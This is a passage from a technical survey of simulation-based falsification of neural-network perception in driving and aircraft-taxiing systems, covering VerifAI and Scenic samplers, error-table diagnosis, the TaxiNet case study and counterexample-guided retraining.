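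A pixel count doesn't detect darkness, glare or a black seat belt on a black shirt. In these cases the tester can ask people to identify the object. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) showed 30 participants 15 images each, all generated to mislead a network. The participants named the object correctly 98% of the time, so the images contained enough information to identify it.

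System-level specifications have the same problem. Dreossi and colleagues reconstructed a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car going straight through an intersection collided with a car turning left. Two lanes of stopped traffic hid each car from the other until just before the impact. A search for collisions will find many in this scenario, but a better detector would prevent few of them. The researchers instead added a simulated "smart intersection" that warned the automated car about the turning one, and varied the starting positions to find out how early the warning had to come.

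### Searching where perception makes a difference

Simulating a closed loop takes much longer than classifying an image, and in many runs the classifier's answer doesn't affect the outcome. Compositional falsification therefore starts by finding the cases where the answer does affect it. Dreossi and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to the automatic emergency braking system.

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one and simulate many combinations of initial speed and initial distance. Call the set of combinations without a collision U⁺.
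2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong. Call the collision-free set U⁻.
3. Take the combinations that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for misclassified images, but only images that can occur in that region.
5. Put the real classifier back, simulate the combinations that go with those images, and keep the ones that end in a collision.

A classification error can decide the result only for combinations inside U⁺ but outside U⁻. Combinations outside U⁺ end in a collision even with perfect perception, so the fault lies elsewhere, and those inside U⁻ are safe even if the classifier is always wrong. The argument assumes that a classifier that is always wrong does at least as much harm as one that is sometimes wrong. This is plausible for a brake that reacts to a single obstacle, but a tester should check it for systems in which flickering detections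 could themselves cause harm, for example by making a car repeatedly start and abort a lane change.

The first experiment used a model built in the simulation program Simulink. The initial speed ranged from 0 to 40 miles per hour, and the initial distance to a stationary car ranged from 0 to 60 metres. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relied on a camera and the classifier AlexNet. The region of uncertainty therefore only had to include distances above 30 metres.

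To find out which pictures AlexNet got wrong, Dreossi and colleagues then interpolated between its results on the 1,000 desert-highway pictures. The resulting function predicts AlexNet's answer anywhere in the cube. On 300 random test pictures, the prediction was wrong for 8.67% with AlexNet and 17.33% with Inception-v3. Dreossi and colleagues chose pictures of cars in the middle of the road in dim light, where the function predicted errors for AlexNet. They matched the car's distance in the picture to its distance in the simulation and ran the whole system.

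| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Sideways position in picture (0 to 1) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 | 12.41 |

In the last two rows, only the car's sideways position in the picture changed, AlexNet recognised the car, and the collision disappeared. The specification only required the distance to stay above zero, so ρ is the smallest distance in the run. Other candidates were harmless, with a ρ of 9.93 when starting at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, and 7.67 at 25 miles per hour and 45 metres. A value of −24.60 must mean that the simulated car drove almost 25 metres past the point of impact, so the size of the number does not measure how severe a real crash would be.

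Inception-v3's isolated failure did not matter because the car in that picture was 4.88 metres away, where the system uses radar and ignores the classifier. At that distance, the modelled system crashes at speeds of 4 miles per hour or more, whatever the classifier reports.

The Simulink study paired each starting point with one picture, whereas a camera on a moving car records many pictures per second. A second study used the driving simulator of the online school Udacity, where the camera continuously fed images to a small network and the car braked whenever the network reported a cow. The network had reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of errors and a single isolated error. They did not use the perfect and always-wrong classifiers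 here, and instead simulated the misclassified cases directly. Most ended in a collision, though the paper gives no count.

### The cost of trying everything

The simplest search is a grid. With ten values for each of six parameters, it needs a million simulations, which take about 347 days at 30 seconds each. A seventh parameter raises this to nine and a half years.

A grid also makes poor use of those runs. Suppose the component fails only when two of the six parameters each lie in a particular 5% of their range. Ten evenly spaced values of a parameter have a 50% chance of including one in that 5%, so the grid has only a 25% chance of finding the failure. If it does, the failure occurs in 10,000 runs, one for each combination of the other four parameters. Random sampling finds the same failure once every 400 runs on average, or every 3 hours and 20 minutes, because each run tries new values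 of all six parameters.

### VerifAI's loop and its samplers

The tester gives VerifAI a simulator, the system under test, a specification, and either a Scenic program or a list of parameter ranges. In each iteration of a loop, VerifAI's sampler picks a scene, and VerifAI sends it to the simulator over a network connection. The simulator runs the scene and returns the trajectory, and VerifAI's monitor calculates a score from it. If the score is too low, VerifAI adds the scene to a list of counterexamples called the error table. The sampler may use the score to pick the next scene. Because VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, researchers have used the toolkit on quite different systems, including a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi.

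In the examples on VerifAI's *Basic Usage* page, the tester sets the number of runs, such as 1,000, and the score below which a run counts as a violation. One example compares the true and predicted labels and uses a limit of 0.5, which suits a score of either 0 or 1. If the tester keeps that limit but switches to a robustness value in metres, VerifAI will also record runs that passed by less than half a metre as violations.

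*Uniform random sampling* doesn't use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. It is a good choice when failures are common, when simulations take little compute, or when the tester also wants to estimate a failure rate.

*Halton sampling* uses no feedback either, but spreads the scenes more evenly. The i-th value is i written in a prime base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, and in base 3 they become 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9. Each parameter has its own prime, so the first scenes for two parameters are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3) and (3/4, 1/9). Later scenes fill the gaps between earlier ones, so the tester can stop at any time. Scenic uses Halton sampling by default for the parameters that it leaves to VerifAI.

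*Cross-entropy sampling* uses past failures to choose new scenes. It divides each parameter's range into intervals, called buckets, and gives each a probability. When a scene fails, the sampler raises the probability of the scene's buckets. For example, if a parameter has five buckets of probability 0.2 and each update moves a tenth of the other buckets' probability to the failing one, a failure in the fourth bucket raises it to 0.28 and lowers the others to 0.18. The method helps when failures lie close together. According to a comment in Scenic's source code, a positive score doesn't cause an update, so the probabilities stay the same until the first violation, even after near misses.

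The sampler also treats each parameter separately. Suppose a detector misses dark cars against dark backgrounds and bright cars against bright ones. Failures then occur equally often at every car brightness and at every background brightness, so both distributions stay flat and the sampler never finds the pattern. Viswanadha and colleagues mention analyzing how parameters vary together as future work.

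*Bayesian optimisation* uses the score itself, so it can learn from near misses. It builds a statistical model that predicts the score of untried scenes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates a scene with a low predicted score or high uncertainty. This suits slow simulations with a few parameters and a score that changes smoothly. Dreossi and colleagues report that samplers guided by the robustness value found failures efficiently in the traffic-cone scenario, but they give no figures. The 2021 comparison did not include Bayesian optimisation. VerifAI also offers simulated annealing. The 2019 paper lists it among the samplers without feedback, but VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page lists it among those with feedback.

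### Several workers and several rules

Viswanadha and colleagues added parallel simulation and another sampler in 2021. They ran seven driving scenarios in CARLA for 30 minutes each, with simulations of up to about 30 seconds. Five simulators running in parallel completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many simulations as one. At the average of these speedups, the million-run grid would still take almost three months. Parallel runs are less useful to samplers that rely on feedback, because these samplers have to choose some scenes before earlier simulations have finished.

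The new sampler takes its name from the multi-armed bandit, a gambler's problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each bucket is a machine, and a counterexample is a win. The sampler chooses the bucket with the highest value of

> Q = μ + √(2 · ln t / T),

where μ is the share of the bucket's scenes that failed, T is how often the sampler has used the bucket, and t is the number of runs so far. After 100 runs, a bucket with 20 failures in 40 scenes has Q = 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98. A bucket with no failures in 5 scenes has Q = 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries that one next. This prevents it from returning to the same kind of failure forever.

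In the seven scenarios, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling, and slightly fewer but more varied ones than cross-entropy sampling. In 2026, *ScenicRules* used the bandit sampler on 200 common and 27 near-accident scenarios, with 30 simulations each, and every rule in the benchmark failed in at least one scenario. This confirms that the benchmark exercises every rule, as intended, but without a comparison with random scenes, it isn't clear how much the sampler contributed.

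The bandit sampler can also handle several rules at once. The tester arranges them in a *rulebook*, a diagram with arrows from more important rules to less important ones. Some pairs of rules may be left unordered. The sampler keeps a counterexample until it finds one that is worse according to the rulebook, then concentrates on the buckets that led to the worse one.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at an intersection where five other cars approached the ego car. Each of five rules required the ego car to stay at least 5 metres from one of them. When the rules had an order of importance, the sampler found a scene that violated four at once, or all five with parallel simulation. Without an order, it found scenes that violated up to three, or four with parallel simulation. Cross-entropy sampling found no failures when the rules were combined into one that counted a run as a failure only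 if it violated all five. This fits the method, which would not have updated on a scene that violated only four rules.

### Scenes that never reach the simulator

When a Scenic program leaves some parameters to VerifAI, VerifAI chooses them before Scenic draws the rest of the scene. If Scenic then rejects the scene, the scene isn't simulated, so there is no score for the sampler's last choice, even though the sampler still requires one.

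When a sampled scene is impossible, Scenic reports a score of 1 unless the tester sets another value. This works for cross-entropy sampling, which ignores positive scores and so learns nothing false from impossible scenes, though it also doesn't learn to avoid them. For other samplers that use feedback, a comment in the source code recommends setting an appropriate value by hand.

No single score for rejected scenes is right. If the scores in a search range from −5 to 30 metres, a 1 looks like a near miss, and Bayesian optimisation will keep returning to the impossible region. A score of 30 will make the sampler avoid that region, but the sampler will also predict high scores for nearby scenes, where cars almost touch instead of overlapping, and those scenes may be the most likely to cause a failure. The sampler's values may also not have caused the rejection, because Scenic could have placed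 some other car badly, and the same values might have worked on the next attempt. The best remedy is to write the program so that few scenes violate its requirements, as `beyond` does for the half-hidden car.

### Gradients through the renderer

All of these samplers treat the renderer and the network as a black box. If g is differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly, a search can work out in which direction to change the scene. Jain and colleagues look for the smallest change π to the scene that alters the network's answer:

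> minimise ‖π‖ such that f(g(s + π)) ≠ f(g(s)).

This is the usual problem of pixel attacks, with the change applied to the scene instead of the image. Let ℓ be a measure of the network's error, ∇ₓℓ its gradient with respect to the pixels, and J the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the scene parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the scene is Jᵀ∇ₓℓ. The simplest of their three methods repeatedly takes a small step that increases the error:

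> sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + α · sign(Jᵀ∇ₓℓ).

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each parameter, so α alone sets the step size. Jain and colleagues used a different α for each kind of parameter, such as 0.15 for the camera angle and 0.002 for the object's corner points, and three people inspected the images to keep them realistic. Their second method limits the total change, and their third minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the network is wrong.

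The first test used images of 3D models in 12 classes, such as aeroplanes, buses and boats. The network VGG-16 classified 98.6% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.5%, 52.9% and 65.7% after the three gradient attacks, and to 27.4% after Halton sampling of the camera angle within ±0.75 radians (43 degrees). Halton sampling used five images per original and kept one that the network misclassified, if there was one. Jain and colleagues therefore call it inefficient. But their own methods also ran for five steps per image, and each step needs a rendering and a gradient, so they saved no renderings. For a second network, ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues write that gradient attacks lowered accuracy the most, but their table shows an accuracy of 46.8% after the best attack and 38.3% after Halton sampling.

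In the second test, they changed cars in road scenes and ran the SqueezeDet detector on the results. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that summarises precision over all confidence levels and object classes. It was 99.4 on the original scenes and stayed above 98 when only one kind of parameter changed, such as colour, weather or position. Changing position and rotation together lowered it to 82, and changing the cars' shape as well lowered it to 65.9. A test that varies one parameter at a time would have missed these drops, as would a specification based on recall, which stayed at 100 for every combination.

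Gradient search needs a differentiable renderer, and CARLA and most game engines don't have one. It also can't move from one car model to another, because that choice is discrete and has no gradient. Finally, it explores only scenes close to its starting point.

### Guided search against random search

Recent comparisons mostly favour guided search. *Dynasto* (2026) tested two automated driving systems and counted only valid and distinct failures. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and slightly alters the scenes that came closest to failing, clearly beat random search on both systems. Using such a search to choose starting conditions for an opponent trained by trial and error produced up to 70% more valid failures than a standard trained opponent alone. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tried to map the dangerous regions of a parameter space from scenes simulated during a search.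 With four parameters and randomly chosen scenes, the map scored only 0.029 out of 1 because hardly any of the scenes were dangerous.

How much guidance can help depends on how rare failures are. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures this rarity with a "degree of difficulty", the percentage of random runs that violate the specification. A lower percentage means a harder problem. A tester can estimate this percentage before choosing a sampler, since 200 random runs of a 30-second simulation take less than two hours.

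In Sorokin and Friedl's study of car interiors, which tested models from 2025, guided search raised the failure rate by a larger factor when failures were rare. The search used a genetic algorithm that also rewarded scenes for being different from earlier ones. When a score of 0.8 or below counted as a failure, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 1.5% of random scenes and 15.2% of guided ones. Under the strict criterion, it failed on 38.2% and 60.0%. The small model MoonDream2 failed on every scene under the strict criterion, so guided search could not raise its failure rate.

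Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing scenes by image similarity and checked how many groups each method reached. When the models answered questions, both random and guided search reached every group for the three public models. In captioning, where the models described the scene in their own words, guided search reached 86% of the groups for Gemini-2.5-Flash and random search only 24%, but for MoonDream2 the figures were 79% and 74%. The paper counts 11 of 12 captioning comparisons of failure rates as wins for guided search, but its table shows nine wins, one tie and two slight losses, with the tie and both losses for MoonDream2.

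## From a counterexample to its cause and a retrained network

A search ends with a list of scenes in which the system failed. To repair the perception component, an engineer has to find out what these scenes have in common and whether that common feature causes the failures. The answer can then help the engineer choose new training images.

### The error table

VerifAI collects failures in an *error table*, which has one row per counterexample and one column per scene parameter. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, introduced it for road pictures that their program assembled from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. They illustrate it with three rows:

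| Surroundings | Background number | Car model | Sideways position | Distance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tunnel | 12 | Toyota | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| forest | 27 | BMW | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| forest | 11 | Toyota | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The sampler sets some columns directly, such as the background number and the brightness. People add others, such as one that labels backgrounds 11 and 27 "forest", because engineers learn more from that label than from a number.

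For columns with categories, Dreossi and colleagues count which combinations occur most often. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind while the other cars faced the camera. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. The count alone can't support this, because a combination may be common among the failures only because the sampler often chose it. If c is the combination, then

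> P(failure | c) = P(failure) · P(c | failure) / P(c).

Here P(c | failure) is 13/500, or 2.6%. Suppose 10% of all scenes fail. If c makes up 0.5% of all scenes, 52% of the scenes with c fail. But if c makes up 2.6% of all scenes, only 10% of them fail, the same as the overall rate. The tester therefore also needs to keep the scenes that passed, or at least know how often the sampler chose each combination.

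For numerical columns, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the failing scenes differ most from one another. If each failing scene is a point s with its numerical parameters as coordinates, it is

> the unit vector v that maximises the variance of v · s over the failing scenes.

Suppose a detector fails whenever the brightness is between 0.20 and 0.25, at any distance between 0 and 1. The failing scenes vary widely in distance but little in brightness, so their first principal component has an entry near 1 for distance, which doesn't affect whether the detector fails, and near 0 for brightness, which does. Dreossi and colleagues first explain the entries this way, but then interpret their own result the opposite way. Their first component had entries of 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness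 and 0.44 for contrast, and they conclude that the network is sensitive to these three.

Neither reading is always right. The detector that misses dark cars against dark backgrounds and bright cars against bright ones fails on scenes that lie along a diagonal, so the first component is about (0.71, 0.71), and both parameters matter. The direction of least variation, (0.71, −0.71), is more useful here because it shows that the two brightness values are nearly equal in every failure.

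Principal components can also mislead when a table mixes unrelated failures, such as some at dawn and others at an intersection. Clustering the rows first sorts them into groups of similar scenes. This requires a distance between scenes, and Dreossi and colleagues define one that would work. It adds the number of categories in which two scenes differ to the ordinary distance between their numerical parameters. Two pictures that differ only in background and car model are 2.0 apart, while two with the same background and models but slightly different positions are 0.48 apart.

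Runs that unfold over time are harder to compare, because a small change in the starting position alters every later value. *Dynasto* therefore describes each failed run as a sequence of events between the tested car and its opponent, and groups the runs by these sequences instead of by positions and speeds.

### How TaxiNet failed

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns both estimates into a steering angle. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system with Scenic, VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane in *Formal Analysis and Redesign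 of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many tests started up to 8 metres away from it, the researchers allowed ten seconds to reach it:

> F[0,10] G(|CTE| ≤ 1.5 m)

At some moment in the first ten seconds, the aircraft must be within 1.5 metres of the line and then stay there until the run ends, after 30 seconds. The rules for F and G give the robustness value:

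> ρ = max over t ≤ 10 of [ min over t′ ≥ t of (1.5 − |CTE(t′)|) ].

An aircraft that strays 33.5 metres from the line late in the run, and no further, gets a ρ of −32.

The Scenic program defined a distribution over six parameters:

| Parameter | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Distance along the runway | uniform from 0 to 2,000 m |
| Offset from the centreline | uniform, up to 8 m to either side |
| Heading | uniform, up to 30° off the centreline |
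| Time of day | uniform from 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none with probability 2/3, otherwise uniform from 25% to 100% |

In dry weather, all cloud types were equally likely, while in rain the program allowed only those that can bring rain. The lowest rain level was 25% because X-Plane did not seem to draw rain below that. The researchers chose the starting positions so that the aircraft could always reach the line in time. They also included a tyre mark on the runway at first, but dropped it when it made hardly any difference.

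Boeing did not tell the testers in Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they couldn't target known gaps in the training data. After the first round of experiments, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. In over 4,000 runs drawn at random from the program, this copy met the specification in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

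VerifAI stored the parameters and ρ of every run, whether it passed or failed. Because there were only six parameters, Fremont and colleagues could plot ρ against one parameter at a time and draw a line through the medians, without needing clustering or principal component analysis.

The plot for time of day showed that TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. Performance varied little with starting point along the runway, except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the median fell as low as −32. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

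In the plot for clouds, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but the reverse was true at 2 pm. The system did very well at noon, so bright light couldn't be the problem. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

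This was still only a correlation. The time of day changes the direction and strength of the light as well as the shadow, so plots of ordinary runs could not separate their effects. The researchers therefore wrote a new program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varied only the time of day, and used Halton sampling to spread the times evenly. They ran it once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The strong afternoon fluctuations appeared in the normal runs but not in those without shadows.

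An intervention, an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, supports a causal claim much better than a pattern in a table. Fremont and colleagues did not run one for the other two explanations. The intersection explanation hardly needs one, since the failures start where the markings disappear from the images. The dim-light explanation is less certain, because the sun is also lower in the early morning and lights the runway from a different direction.

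To check whether the controller was at fault, the researchers reran the counterexamples with the true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the specification, so all of the failures depended on wrong estimates from the network. A controller that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates might still have coped with some of the network's mistakes.

### What retraining fixed

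Fremont and colleagues trained the first new version of TaxiNet on fresh scenes from the same program, taking one image from each. They kept the same training settings and training set size. For a second version, they chose the scenes by Halton sampling. Both versions still failed at the intersection, so for a third they used a program that raised the probability of starting between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 0.2 to 0.5, and of starting in the first 400 metres, where the network also had trouble, from 0.2 to 0.35.

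| Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, more from the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Random and Halton sampling are practically equal in the middle column, since a one-point difference can easily arise by chance in 4,000 runs. The difference in the last column, about 156 runs against 24, is too large for that. With the new images, TaxiNet performed consistently throughout the day under every type of cloud.

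The biggest gain, from 55.2% to 82%, came with training images from the general program, which the researchers had written before they knew of any failure, so they did not use the diagnosis to produce these images. The test runs also came from this program. The new network was therefore tested on the kind of scene it had trained on, which could account for much of the improvement.

The diagnosis only partly helped with the intersection. The third version rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway. The Halton version would probably be the better choice for a runway without an intersection. Fremont and colleagues suggest larger training sets and say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

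VerifAI also found the weak spots automatically, using cross-entropy sampling. It started from the general program and ran about 1,200 simulations with the first retrained version. By the end, the sampler gave about 79% probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400, and 5% to the first 200 metres. The plots had shown the worst performance in these same places.

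Training on the failures that a search finds is called counterexample-guided retraining, and it goes back to the 2018 paper that introduced the error table. Dreossi and colleagues rendered scenes, kept those that the detector SqueezeDet got wrong, added half to the training set and saved the rest for testing. Before retraining, the detector had learned from 1,500 images and reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on ordinary test images. On counterexamples found by random sampling, it reached only 61.7% and 74.3%, as expected for images selected because it misclassified them. Adding 750 such counterexamples to the training set raised these figures to 76.3% and 86.7%. Enlarging the training set in the usual way, by cropping, flipping and blurring existing images, raised them only to 69.1% and 80.8%.

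The comparison lacks a third training set with 750 extra scenes drawn at random, whether or not the detector got them wrong. Unlike cropped copies, counterexamples add new scenes, so the benefit may have come from the new scenes rather than from the failures. In the appendix of the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues make this comparison by continuing to train the first retrained version on its old images plus 20% new ones. The network met the specification in 85% of runs when the new images were more scenes from the general program, stayed at 82% when they came from the failure distribution that cross-entropy sampling had found, and fell to 73% when they showed only intersections.

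Dreossi and colleagues repeated their loop to see whether the counterexamples would run out. Finding them took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They call this growing effort an informal measure of increasing assurance. It suggests failures were becoming rarer, at least within the 14 parameters the program varied.

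The error table also made the search faster. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to the car models, backgrounds and parameters that stood out in the table, it found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Halton sampling found 287 without the table, so most of the gain was possible without it. Retraining with 250 of the table-guided images worked about as well as retraining with 750 others.

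### SqueezeDet in Grand Theft Auto V

The 2019 Scenic paper includes three experiments with SqueezeDet, a small detector that is now outdated. In the first, Fremont and Yue trained it on 4,000 images of one to four cars, then tested it on general scenes and on separate sets generated for sunny noon and rainy midnight. Precision was 83.1% on general scenes, 85.7% at noon and 72.8% at midnight, while recall stayed between 92.6% and 94.3%. At midnight the detector still found most of the cars but reported more boxes that did not match one. The midnight scenes were both dark and wet, so the experiment doesn't show whether darkness or rain caused the drop in precision.

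The second experiment used the half-hidden car. Fremont and Yue took 5,000 images from an existing data set, collected by letting Grand Theft Auto V's own drivers roam through the game. They replaced 250 of them, or 5%, with images from the occlusion program, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

| Training images | Precision, occluded cars | Recall, occluded cars | Precision, original test set | Recall, original test set |
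|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| With 5% occlusion images | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

If the ± values are standard deviations over the eight runs, the gain in precision on occluded cars is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gain in recall is about as large as its standard error and could be due to chance. Performance on the original test set did not get worse. But the occluded test cars came from the same five-line program as the new training images.

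The third experiment started from an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. SqueezeDet had reported three cars, so its precision there was 33.3%. The researchers wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each program. If precision rises when a feature varies, the feature's original value contributed to the mistake.

| What varied | Precision (%) |
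|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3 |
| Background | 50.5 |
| Position and angle, slightly | 62.8 |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1 |
| Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9 |
| Any position and angle | 67.5 |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3 |
| Position, staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4 |
| Position, staying close, and car model | 58.6 |

Recall was between 98.6% and 100% throughout, so the detector almost always found the car, but it also reported others that weren't there. Car model and colour seemed most important at first. Later results suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle mattered more. Varying the model raised precision only from 53.1% to 58.6% among close cars, and Fremont and Yue concluded that the model mattered little for them.

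They also concluded that the background mattered least, but the table makes this doubtful. Varying the model and colour gave 80.3% in the original spot but only 61.3% when the background varied too. If the background were irrelevant, these numbers would be about equal. Changing one feature at a time can miss such combined effects, as in Jain and colleagues' road scenes.

Fremont and Yue retrained the detector after replacing a tenth of its 4,000 training images, then tested it on 400 general scenes. Using images of close cars as the replacements raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4% and lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using images of close cars at a shallow viewing angle raised precision only to 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misclassified picture lowered precision to 78.7%, probably because the detector overfitted to that picture. These results are better evidence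 than the occlusion result because the general test scenes did not come from the close-car program.

### From failures to readable rules

Plotting one parameter at a time becomes impractical when there are dozens of them. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) used a program to look for the rules instead. They wrote four Scenic programs for Grand Theft Auto V and rendered 950 images from each to learn from and another 950 for testing. They marked an image as correct if SqueezeDet's F1 score on it, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8. If SqueezeDet finds the only car in an image but also draws one extra box, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3, so the image is marked incorrect.

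Kim and colleagues extracted rules in two ways. A decision tree splits the scenes repeatedly, each time at the value of one parameter that best separates the images SqueezeDet got right from those it got wrong, and each path through the tree is a rule. The anchors method starts from one image and looks for conditions under which the result nearly always stays the same. Because this requires many trials, they first trained a fast model to predict from the scene parameters whether SqueezeDet would be right, and applied anchors to that model.

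An engineer can paste such a rule into the Scenic program as a requirement and generate new scenes to check it. In the first scenario, a car stood illegally on a traffic island, and SqueezeDet failed on 34.7% of the images. The best failure rule required the car to be a particular model, the Pranger, and within 8.84 metres. SqueezeDet failed on 87.2% of 500 new images that followed this rule. The success rule essentially required the car to be more than 11 metres away. Like the 2019 experiment, these results suggest that SqueezeDet has trouble with close cars, although the two copies were trained on different images.

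The rule for the fourth scenario was less instructive. It raised the failure rate from 10.4% to 57.3%, but it named three exact car models and limited the amount of red, green or blue in two of the cars. If the program chose each model at random from the 14 available, only one scene in 2,744 would have these three models in these places, even before the colour limits. Kim and colleagues say the rule covers 87% of the feature space, which is hard to reconcile with this. They also report that the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero, so the rules describe small groups of failures and miss most of the others.

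The method did worst in the second scenario, where the best rule raised the failure rate only from 27.7% to 44.9%. Kim and colleagues suspect the cause was pedestrians that the game placed at random near the camera, though the program contained none. SqueezeDet often misidentified them as cars. The game did not record the pedestrians, so the table had no column for them and no method could have found a rule about them.

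Rules can also restrict a detector's use instead of guiding its retraining. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns ten fuzzy rules for the YOLOv5 detector, meaning that a rule's conditions can be partly true. One rule prohibits using the detector on city streets at night in clear weather if visibility falls into a certain group of conditions.

In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) look for causes of failure that nobody listed beforehand. They give an image-editing model a picture that the tested network handles correctly and ask it to change one feature, such as the colour of the car ahead. A second model compares the edited pictures that make the network fail with the originals and describes the differences in words. One tested network drives a car in the CARLA simulator and must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres in the same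 lane. It failed when the car ahead was blue, green or teal, and teal was not on the researchers' list of colours.

As with the forest roads, a colour might be common among the failures only because the editing model uses it often. To test this, the next round recolours the original cars only in that colour and checks whether the network fails. But an editing model may also change other things in the picture, whereas a simulator given a new colour value leaves the other parameters alone. The researchers therefore had to check whether each edited picture still met the requirement's conditions, and some did not.

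### Causes inside a simulator

Fremont and colleagues switched off the shadows in the renderer and kept the scene s and the network f the same. If g draws shadows and g′ doesn't, they found scenes in which the system fails with f(g(s)) but not with f(g′(s)), so the shadows drawn by X-Plane cause failures in X-Plane. The test can't show whether the network is reacting to any long dark shape on the runway, in which case real shadows would cause the same trouble, or to something peculiar to the simulator's shadows, such as unusually sharp edges.

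The retraining results have the same restriction. Boeing's network was trained and tested in X-Plane, and SqueezeDet in Grand Theft Auto V. A network can improve on such a test by learning how a particular program draws shadows or close cars. Dreossi and colleagues deliberately used synthetic images for both training and testing so that all the data came from the same source, and they named real road images as a next step.

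In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) start from real photographs instead. Their networks estimate a driver's head position or the location of facial features.

1. They group the photographs that a network got wrong by which of its neurons contributed most to the output.
2. For each group, a genetic algorithm searches for simulator settings whose images the network processes in a similar way and also gets wrong.
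3. It then searches for similar images that the network gets right.
4. A rule-learning program compares the two sets and returns conditions such as "head turned by more than 50 degrees".
5. The simulator generates new training images that meet these conditions.

The third step supplies passing scenes close to the failing ones, so a feature that both share can't be mistaken for the cause. Fahmy and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. They tested on real photographs, but those for head position were 500 pictures of one person. Before retraining, one head-position network was right on 87% of simulated test images and 52% of real ones, while the facial-feature network was right on 43% of simulated images and 80% of real ones.

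Whether a diagnosis carries over from simulated to real images also depends on whether the network uses the same parts of both. *C-DFF* (2026) tests this on road photographs from the KITTI data set and their simulated counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2. For each pair, it measures how much the network's decision depends on each kind of object. The results differed between networks, and in some cases the decision depended on different objects in the two images. These results may depend on the tools used to find the decisive pixels and divide the image into objects, a question the paper leaves for future work.

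## Proving a property for every scene in a parameter range

When Dreossi and colleagues stopped their fourth round of search after more than 50 hours, they could not tell whether the detector would still fail on some scene their program could generate, which only a proof can settle. A search only requires running the renderer g on one scene after another, so it is possible even with a commercial game whose code is not public. A proof requires a mathematical description of g, because it has to cover f(g(s)) for a whole region of S at once.

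### The simulator as part of a formula

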